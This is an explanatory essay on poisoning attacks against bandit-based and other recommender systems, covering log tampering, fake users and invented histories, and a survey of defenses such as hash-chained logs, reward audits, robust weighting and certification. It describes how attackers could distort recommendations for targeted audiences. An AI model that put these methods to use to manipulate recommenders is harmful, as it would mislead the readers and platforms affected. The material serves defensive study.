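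Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, describe one way working recommenders could be exposed. Large systems use separate parts to choose the arm, collect the reward and update the policy. An attacker could interfere when the system matches a reward to the arm it showed, or when it sends the matched records on for training. The attacker may be able to do this without access to the program that serves the pages.

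With Microsoft's Personalizer, a contextual bandit that other companies could rent, the customer's software reported each reward to Microsoft in a separate message, so part of the training data came from outside the service that did the learning. Microsoft's *Personalizer documentation* gives October 1, 2026 as the service's retirement date. Companies may plausibly guard such data less carefully than their code, since many teams need click data for other purposes. But Jun and colleagues offer no evidence for this, and practice must differ from company to company.

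Altering the data also leaves the code intact, so an engineer who inspects the program after a strange recommendation will find nothing wrong with it. Every reader, including the editors, can see a pinned story, whereas a poisoned log can affect mainly one group and look like a change in that group's taste. The evidence may not last, because Microsoft deleted Personalizer's logged rewards after seven days by default. While the log exists, the changes can still be easy to notice, as they were in the largest Yahoo attack, which increased total clicks by a third.

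These replies apply only to a small group of attackers, such as an employee, contractor or intruder who can write to the data but not to the code or the editors' tools, or who could change the recommendation directly but wants to avoid notice. Anyone else has to supply clicks from outside, which is a different attack and one the objection doesn't apply to.

### What manipulation has anyone observed?

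The best evidence of outsiders manipulating feedback comes from Amazon. *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck, Overgoor and colleagues, 2022) uses direct observations of which sellers were buying reviews, whereas most research on fake reviews has to guess which ones are fake. The study found that these sellers' products tend to share reviewers, so they cluster in the network that links products to reviewers.

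The researchers then looked for the same pattern among all 65,000 products in Amazon's home and kitchen category, which had 11 million reviews by 6.1 million people. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, about 1,500 products, or 2.3%, stood out as likely buyers, and their model supported a large share of those suspicions. This figure is an estimate, unlike the first group of sellers, which is direct evidence of manipulation.

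Sellers buy fake reviews through large private groups on Facebook and other sites. They refund the purchase in return for a five-star review and sometimes add a commission. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) tracked such products in *The Market for Fake Reviews* and found that their average ratings and numbers of reviews rose significantly, but only for a short period. The researchers used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy to isolate the effect of manipulated ratings on sales, and found that it was large. After sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for newer products. This suggests that the sellers who bought reviews were mostly selling low-quality goods.

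The study measured ratings and sales, not Amazon's recommendations. Still, a paid reviewer who buys the product also creates a purchase record. A recommender that learned from purchases would count that purchase as a success, even if the platform later deleted the review. Paid reviews therefore resemble fake clicks on a target arm. However, each one costs the seller a refund, and they promote the product to everyone rather than to one kind of visitor.

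Newer evidence is less direct. *Determinants of multimodal fake review generation in China’s E-commerce platforms* (2024) describes a considerable volume of fake reviews on Taobao, Jingdong and Pinduoduo. It relies on questionnaires about what shoppers think causes fake reviews, so it cannot show how common such reviews are.

None of these works documents a case in which someone poisoned the log of a working bandit. For a real example, *Beyond Reward Suppression* (October 2026) cited purchased reviews on Amazon instead. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened. A company would not notice altered rewards unless it looked for them, and it would have little reason to announce any it found.

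### Poisoning tests on other recommenders

Two recent studies tested attacks in which outsiders add fake users or invented histories to recommenders that are not bandits. In both studies the attacker cannot see inside the recommender, so in that respect the tests are more realistic than the 2018 experiments.

In *IndirectAD*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked three recommenders based on collaborative filtering. Earlier attacks typically needed fake users equal to at least 1% of a site's user base. *IndirectAD* uses 0.1% or 0.05%, and works by associating the item it promotes with another that is easier to recommend. The attack succeeds when the promoted item appears among a user's top 20 recommendations.

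On data from Amazon's book section, the promoted book was not in the top 20 for anyone in the intended audience before the attack. With 0.1% fake users, it reached the top 20 for 0.8% to 1.1% of that audience, depending on the recommender. That fell to between 0.1% and 0.5% with 0.05% fake users. An older attack with the same numbers of fake users never exceeded 0.1%, about the rate for a book picked at random.

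These are small effects on small data sets. The two shares of fake users correspond to ten and five accounts. Every success rate for the book data is a multiple of 1/1,050, so the best result may represent only 12 people. On MovieLens, 5% to 7% of users already had the promoted film in their top 20, and the attack with 0.05% fake users raised that share by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Without any attack, the share differed by up to 0.6 points between runs, so those gains could be due to chance.

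Mao and colleagues point out that 0.05% of the users on a million-user site is 500 accounts. They did not test whether an attacker could create and keep that many. Many platforms limit how many accounts people can register from one device or internet address, and look for automated behavior.

In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects on generative recommenders. These produce the code of the next item piece by piece, much as a language model produces text, and some large short-video platforms already use them. The attacker tries to make the system recommend a chosen item to people who have just interacted with a particular popular item. Like the bandit attack, this targets one context instead of the whole audience.

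The table gives the increase in how often the promoted item appeared in the top ten for those people.

| Invented histories in the training data | Industrial products (Amazon) | Office products (Amazon) | Short videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 36.7 points | 21.5 points | 23.2 points |
| 1% | 52.4 points | 33.9 points | 23.0 points |

Recommendations for other people stayed about as accurate as before, with a small drop for the short videos. An established fraud detector did hardly better than chance, catching at most 1.2% of the fake users at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine ones. The attacker does not need to be sophisticated, since a much cruder version of the attack still added 43 points for industrial products with 1% invented histories.

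The success rates in the two studies are not comparable. *IndirectAD* counts successes across a broad audience, while *AlignPoison* counts them only among people who have just encountered the popular item, so the number of people affected depends on how many encounter it. The experiments in *AlignPoison* also used public data and fairly small models, not a live service, and its attacker must be able to query the recommender many times.

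The newer attackers poisoned a similar share of the data to that in the Yahoo experiment, but they had far less access and reached only some of the people they targeted. Together, these tests suggest that replacing a linear bandit with a more modern recommender does not remove the threat.

### One audience, one article

An attacker who targets one political audience could promote articles that reinforce or change its opinions, as Jun and colleagues point out, or could keep an important article from reaching it.

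How precisely an attacker could target readers by political opinion depends on what the site records about them. The New York Times' bandits did not use political affiliation in 2019. One version used location, with seven regions in the United States and six elsewhere, and another used the share of a reader's page views in each section of the newspaper. Each US region contains millions of people of every political opinion, so attacking a region would be a poor way to reach readers with a particular view. Reading habits are a closer substitute for political views. By December 2023, according to The New York Times' *Personalization*, the newspaper was also using the topics readers follow and locations that could be as specific as a zip code.

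On a newspaper's site, the attacker could also promote only articles that the newspaper had published and considered suitable for that part of the page, so the attack could distort the selection of news but not insert a false story. The New York Times also aims to give all its readers the same judgment of the day's most important news, which protects the biggest stories from being hidden. A platform where anyone can post has neither of these limits, so an attack there could spread something false.

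How much a changed selection affects people's opinions is uncertain. *Notable links* (2026), a commentary on a study of X's feed algorithm, describes the effect on political views as large enough to swing an election, but notes that studies of other algorithms reached different results. An entire feed is a much stronger influence than one article in one position, and for most articles, a day of extra exposure would probably change few minds. The risk is greater when timing matters, such as when one group of voters does not see a correction until after an election. Other readers would still see the correction in its usual place, so they would have no reason to suspect that it was missing for anyone else.

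## What can the operator of a log do?

A site can defend itself while it stores the log, when it trains on the log, and before it deploys the new policy. In the attack that Ma and colleagues describe, the attacker edits the log in the hours between logging and retraining, so the most direct defense is to prevent edits during that time, or at least to make them detectable.

### Protecting the stored records

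The programs that record clicks only need to add records, and the training program only needs to read them. If neither has permission to change existing records, an intruder who takes over one of them cannot edit rewards already logged. Some administrators will still need broader permissions, for example to repair a damaged database, so the site also needs a way to detect edits.

One common way to detect changes to a log is a hash chain. A cryptographic hash function turns any data into a short code, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same code. For each record, the site computes a code from the record and the previous code. If someone later changes a reward, that record's code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute all the codes, so the site must keep a copy of the latest one on a system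 the intruder cannot reach. Before each retraining, the site recomputes the chain and stops if the last code differs from the copy.

This check detects a single flipped reward as reliably as 82 of them, but it only protects records that the site has already sealed. Clicks can arrive minutes late, so the site has to wait before sealing a reward, and an intruder who alters the incoming messages can still falsify it. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe two remedies: a secure channel for the rewards and an audit of the data. They note that both are generally costly. The chain also cannot detect fake interactions, because the site really did record those visits.

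### Checking a sample of rewards

Some sites may have a second, independent record of their clicks, such as the raw messages from visitors' browsers. If that record is complete, a program can compare every logged reward with it. If each check takes staff time, the operator can check a random sample. The table shows how many checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false reward in each of the three Yahoo attacks, based on the published numbers of flips.

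| | Most frequent context | Middle context | Least frequent context |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rewards in the log | 82 | 9 | 19 |
| Checks needed among all 8,000 records | about 290 | about 2,260 | about 1,170 |
| Checks needed among clicks only | 11 | 73 | 39 |

These attacks turned non-clicks into clicks, so the operator can look for them by checking only the logged clicks, which takes far less work because clicks are rare. An attacker who expected this could remove clicks from rival articles instead. Honest errors can also cause mismatches, such as when a click arrives too late and appears in the browser's messages but not in the log. A click that appears only in the log is harder to explain as an honest error.

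Rangi and colleagues studied how many checks a bandit needs to perform normally despite an attack, which is a harder goal than noticing one. Their bandit has no contexts, and the attacker can alter any reward while it runs. The simplest solution is to verify every reward until the system is confident which arm is best, and then to choose that arm forever and ignore all later rewards. The attacker then has nothing left to influence. The number of checks is on the order of

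Σ ln T / Δ_a²

where T is the number of visits, Δ_a is the gap between the average rewards of the best arm and arm a, and the sum runs over the other arms. They also proved that the number of checks has to grow at least in proportion to log T if the system is to keep its normal regret.

The logarithm grows slowly, but small gaps between click rates make the number of checks large. With a million visits and click rates of 3% and 2%, the formula gives about 138,000 checks, ignoring constants. A method that accounted for the low variance of rare clicks would need far fewer. A newspaper would also have to start again with every new article.

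Another of their algorithms makes at most B checks and keeps the loss to around T/√B, however much the attacker alters. This guarantee only holds if the attacker commits to each change before seeing which arm the system picks, so it doesn't cover someone who edits a finished log, where every choice is already visible.

### Looking for implausible clicks

Without a trusted copy, the operator can look for patterns that genuine clicks rarely produce. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, propose such a test for bandits without contexts. An arm's genuine rewards all come from the same distribution, so their running average should settle down. With high probability, the average of the first n rewards always lies within

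β(n) = √((2σ²/n) · ln(π²Kn²/(3δ)))

of the true average, where σ measures the noise, K is the number of arms and δ is the accepted probability of a false alarm. The test draws an interval of this half-width around each running average. If the intervals for some arm have no point in common, it raises an alarm.

The test works best against attackers who interfere with a running system and abruptly lower a rival's rewards. Wang and colleagues proved that, under some conditions, no attack on UCB or epsilon-greedy can succeed undetected with little manipulation. For cases where those conditions don't hold, they built an attack that passes the test. Whether the conditions hold depends partly on the first reward the system receives.

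This test has much less to detect in an edited log. With 20 arms, σ = ½ and δ = 0.05, the half-width after 400 records is still 0.155. Even in the largest Yahoo attack, if the false clicks were spread evenly through the log, article 8's running average would have been near its final value throughout.

The rounding step in the Yahoo attacks leaves a clearer trace. It flips the most influential non-clicks to clicks, so an operator who ranks the target article's records by their influence on the target context will find only clicks at the top. In the attack on the middle context, at least the top nine records would be clicks. At a click rate of 3%, the chance of nine genuine clicks in a row is about 2 in 100 trillion.

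The operator does not know the target context, but can repeat the ranking for every context and article in the log. With 8,000 contexts and 20 articles, there are 160,000 rankings, far too few for such a run to appear by chance. An attacker who expected this check could flip only some of the most influential records, but would then need more flips in total. A sudden change in many visitors' recommendations is another possible but less specific warning sign.

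### Training on a log that may contain false rewards

An operator who finds no false rewards may still want to limit the damage from any they missed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that some damage is unavoidable in the worst case. If an attacker can alter a share f of the records and the model has d weights, no learner can guarantee getting closer than about d·f to the best policy.

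This is because the attacker can concentrate on one part of the log. If the log covers d separate combinations of context and arm, at least one of them has no more than 1/d of the records. An attacker who alters a share f of the log can therefore alter a share d·f of that combination's records. The largest Yahoo attack concentrated on article 8 in this way.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which no analysis of the log can reveal whether it was poisoned. Suppose arm 1 has 10% of the records and a click rate of 55%, and arm 2 has the rest and a click rate of 50%. Arm 1 may be better, or its true rate may be 45% and an attacker may have changed 1% of the log's records from non-clicks to clicks. A learner that does well whenever its log is clean has to choose arm 1, so it chooses the worse arm if the log is poisoned. To avoid this, the operator needs information from outside the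 log, such as an upper limit on how many records an attacker could have altered.

Given such a limit, the learner can reduce the weight of records that have an unusually large influence. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, do this for a running system. In their version of ridge regression, record i gets the weight

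w_i = min(1, τ / ‖x_i‖_{V⁻¹})

where x_i is its context, V now counts each record by its weight, and τ is a threshold that the operator chooses. The norm is the one in the exploration bonus, so it is large for visitors unlike the arm's past audience. Their records get less weight.

This puts a ceiling on the harm from each false reward. Changing reward i by c_i moves the estimate for a context x* by w_i c_i x*ᵀV⁻¹x_i. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this shift is at most

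‖x*‖_{V⁻¹} · w_i‖x_i‖_{V⁻¹} · |c_i|

and the weighting keeps the middle factor at or below τ. If ζ is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, they can move the estimate by at most τζ‖x*‖_{V⁻¹} together. In a click log, ζ is simply the number of flips.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, adapted the method to stored data. The weights and V depend on each other, so the researchers start with every weight at 1 and recompute the weights until they roughly settle. They also subtract an uncertainty bonus instead of adding one, so that the learner avoids choices for which the log has little data.

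In the earlier news site example, 99 politics readers and 3 sports readers had seen article A. With λ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the politics readers' records keep their full weight, while each sports reader's record gets a weight of about 0.12. One false click from a sports reader then raises A's estimate for that group by 0.09 instead of 0.25, but a genuine click from a sports reader also loses influence. A false click from a politics reader still raises A's estimate by 0.01, as it did without the weighting.

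The weights would therefore give little protection against the Yahoo attacks. Yahoo showed its articles at random, so most of an article's records carried roughly the same amount of information. Reducing all their weights by the same factor hardly changes the estimate.

### How large is the guaranteed error?

Ye and colleagues prove that if the log covers every direction of the context space well, corruption adds an error of about dζ/n per visit, where n is the number of records. This matches the best worst-case guarantee any method can give. They assume that the operator knows ζ, but in their experiments they tuned the threshold.

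Each of the 20 articles has its own six weights, so d is 120, and the error term for the largest Yahoo attack, with 82 flips, is 120 × 82/8,000 = 1.23. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, this limit gives no protection. Even if d were 6, the count of numbers in each context, the term would be 0.06, twice the average click rate of 0.03. With d at 120, the attacks with 19 and 9 flips give 0.29 and 0.14, and two flips give 0.03. These figures ignore constants, and the true error in a particular log may be smaller than the worst case.

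If the gap between the articles stays the same, a longer log does not lower the ζ/n an attack needs, so it does not help by itself. The guarantee is useful only if something else, such as limited access, keeps the number of changes small.

A guarantee can also fail to protect a rare context if it covers only the average visitor. The most frequent target context made up 3.4% of Yahoo's test visits. If an attack reduced the click rate on those visits from 3% to zero, the average loss over all visits would be only 0.001. Zhang and colleagues state their results as averages of this kind, but when the log has full coverage, their proof bounds the worst-case error, so the bound applies to every context. Ye and colleagues state their result for each starting context separately, provided that the log contains enough information about the best choice there. A rare context can have a guarantee, but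 in Yahoo's log that guarantee would be too weak to matter.

The guarantee for a running system has a similar problem. Over T visits, the algorithm by He and colleagues loses on the order of d√T + dζ clicks if the operator knows ζ. If the operator doesn't know ζ, the algorithm can still keep the loss on the order of d√T as long as ζ is at most √T. They proved that above that level, no algorithm that is nearly optimal on clean data can guarantee a useful result. With d = 120, the loss per visit falls below 0.03 only after 16 million visits. By then √T is 4,000, and an attacker who flips 0.1% of the rewards has made 16,000 changes.

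Later work has kept much of this framework. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) describes that dependence on ζ as optimal, and *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) assumes that the operator knows the limit on corruption.

Robust methods can work better in practice than their guarantees suggest. Ye and colleagues trained three simulated robots on logs with deliberately altered rewards. Weighting raised their scores from 243 to 1,017, from 606 to 1,433, and from 651 to 751. In *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026), an attacker interfered with 1,000 of 20,000 rounds of a simulated contextual bandit. The robust method's relative regret was 1.33%, compared with 2.01% for an ordinary method. Without an attack, both had a relative regret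 of 0.76%. The attacker made one arm look worse wherever it was the best choice, but did not try to fix the recommendation for a chosen context.

### Working backward from the attack

Robust learning allows for false rewards anywhere in the log. In 2021 Banihashem and colleagues proposed a defense that instead uses the pattern an efficient attacker leaves behind. The defender sees only the poisoned rewards, and assumes that the attacker made the smallest change that gives the target policy a lead of ε. Many sets of true rewards could have led such an attacker to these poisoned ones. The defender chooses the policy π that does best in the worst of those cases:

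maximize over π the minimum over R of the score of π under R

subject to the smallest attack on R producing the observed rewards

For a single decision without contexts, their general theorem implies that the defender should choose at random, with equal probability, among the target and the rivals that appear exactly ε below it. The smallest attack leaves every rival it lowered at that distance. Each of those rivals may be better than it looks by some unknown amount, and the target must then be worse than it looks by the sum of those amounts. With equal probabilities, these differences cancel out in the defender's expected reward.

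In the two-article example, the real-valued attack left A's estimate for politics readers at 0.355 and B's at 0.345. The defended site would show each article to half of these readers, for an average of 0.35. The estimates in the original log, 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B, also average 0.35. The site would lose 0.25 per visit compared with always showing B, instead of the 0.5 it would lose by always showing A.

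Banihashem and colleagues proved that the defended policy always scores at least as well under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. When choices do not affect which situation comes next, as in a bandit, the defense also cuts the loss by about half or more, apart from terms about the size of the margin. When choices do affect later situations, it can sometimes do worse than the attacker's policy. In one such system, a chain of four situations, it still helped. The attacker's policy scored −0.42 on the true rewards, the defended one 0.03 and the best possible one 0.34. (A caption in the paper gives −0.42 as the attacker's score on the poisoned rewards, but the comparison makes sense only if it is the score on the true ones.)

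The operator has to guess an upper limit on the attacker's margin. If the guess is too low, the defense returns exactly the policy the attacker wanted, and an attacker can exploit this by changing the data more to get a larger margin. If the guess is high and nobody has attacked, the site may needlessly split its traffic between the best arm and the runner-up.

Random noise also breaks the ties that the defense looks for. In tests, adding noise after the attack reduced the defense's benefit. Counting near-ties as ties helped when there was noise but could lower the score when there was none. Click logs have the same problem, because flipping rewards moves scores in steps. The Yahoo attacks changed no rival's rewards and probably lifted the target well past the leader, so the operator could not expect to find rivals exactly one margin below the target.

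### Certifying a recommendation

A certificate is a proof that a particular choice would have been the same if an attacker had altered up to r records. In *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) produce certificates with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much effect on the result. They train 50 policies with different noise and let them vote on the action in each situation. If the winning action's lead is large enough, they can certify with 99.9% confidence that altering up to r records could not have changed the winner. They also certify a minimum for the policy's expected total reward.

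They tested the method on video games, with 2 million records for each game. The table gives the results for DQN, one of their learning algorithms.

| | Freeway | Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with no added noise | 20.1 | 385 |
| Average score with the most noise | 16.0 | 268 |
| Altered records tolerated per action, least noise | 128 | 3 |
| Altered records tolerated per action, most noise | 160 | 18 |

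Even 160 records are only 0.008% of the log, while the smallest Yahoo attack changed 0.1%. The paper's headline figure of 7% comes from a guarantee that limits how much of the expected score a policy can lose. In Freeway, an attacker could alter about 7% of the recorded games (70 of 976), and the policy would still be certain to keep at least half its expected score. Such a guarantee offers little protection for a rare target context, because an attack on it barely affects the total reward. An operator worried about one group of readers would instead need a certificate for a single action.

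If the only threat is flipped rewards, the operator of a linear bandit can compute, without adding noise, the fewest flips that would change the current recommendation. The operator can run the sorting method described earlier on the current log, once for each arm other than the one currently recommended, and take the smallest result.

After the six-flip attack on the two-article log, A leads by only 0.1, so two flips would put B back in front. The operator can look for recommendations that only a few flips would change, and check the clicks behind them first. A low number of flips does not prove that anyone has tampered with the log, since it also occurs when two articles are equally popular.

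### Testing the new policy before launch

A site can use old records to estimate how many clicks a new policy would get, which is called off-policy evaluation. Yahoo researchers published one such method in 2011. Evaluation seems like a safeguard, since a policy that recommends an unpopular article should get a low estimate.

The operator can't detect the attack by evaluating the policy on the same poisoned log. Suppose the attacker in the two-article example adds three clicks to A and removes three from B. Among politics readers, A rises from one click in nine showings to four, and B falls from six in nine to three, so the evaluation favors the poisoned policy.

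Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, showed that a small change to the data can greatly distort such estimates. They calculated which records had the most influence on the estimated value of a policy and altered those. Changing 3% to 5% of the recorded situations produced errors of more than 340% in a simulation of HIV treatment and 100% in a simulated driving task. Their method can alter either the descriptions of situations or the rewards, but their experiments altered only the descriptions.

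The five evaluation methods tested differed widely. Weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to logged actions that the new policy would also choose, had an error of at most 0.1% in the HIV simulation but 100% in the driving task. Part of the weakness came from having to estimate how the old policy made its choices, because an attacker can distort that estimate. A site that records the probability of each choice, as MSN did, avoids this problem but is still vulnerable to false rewards.

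Evaluation is a safeguard if it uses records that the attacker could not edit, but its value depends on the size of the target group. For Yahoo's most frequent context, roughly 275 later visits would have shown article 8. Those visits would include about 8 clicks at a click rate of 3%, but 55 at the 20% estimated from the poisoned log. For the middle context, only about 5 visits would have shown the target article, and for the rarest context probably none. A live trial on a small share of visitors has the same limitation.

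### What each defense requires

The defenses differ in what the operator has to know, what they cost, and whether they also work against fake interactions.

| Defense | What the operator needs | Main cost | Use against fake interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing the log | A separate place for the latest code | Engineering work | None |
| Checking rewards | A trusted second source | Time for each check | Only if the check can identify fake visitors |
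| Down-weighting records | A limit on total corruption | Less influence for unusual genuine visitors | Possible, within that limit |
| Working backward | A limit on the attacker's margin | Lost clicks if there was no attack | None, because it assumes edited rewards |
| Certificates from noisy training | A limit on the number of altered records | 50 trained policies and lower scores | Yes, added records count as alterations |
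| Evaluation before launch | Records the attacker cannot edit | Delay | Only if fake visitors are absent from those records |

None of the papers that propose these defenses reports a test against Ma and colleagues' attack. Ye and colleagues used simulated robots, Liu and colleagues used games, and Wang and colleagues used simulated bandits without contexts. Banihashem and colleagues came closest. Their attacker solves a very similar quadratic program, but in small systems where each situation has its own separate rewards.

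Sealing the log and comparing it with the raw click messages is the better starting point for a site worried about edited rewards. Neither step requires guessing the attacker's budget or margin, and both protect rare contexts as well as common ones. Fake interactions are harder to deal with because the log accurately records what the fake visitors did. The training methods that could help against them all require a limit on the number of false records, and the operator cannot learn that number from the log.
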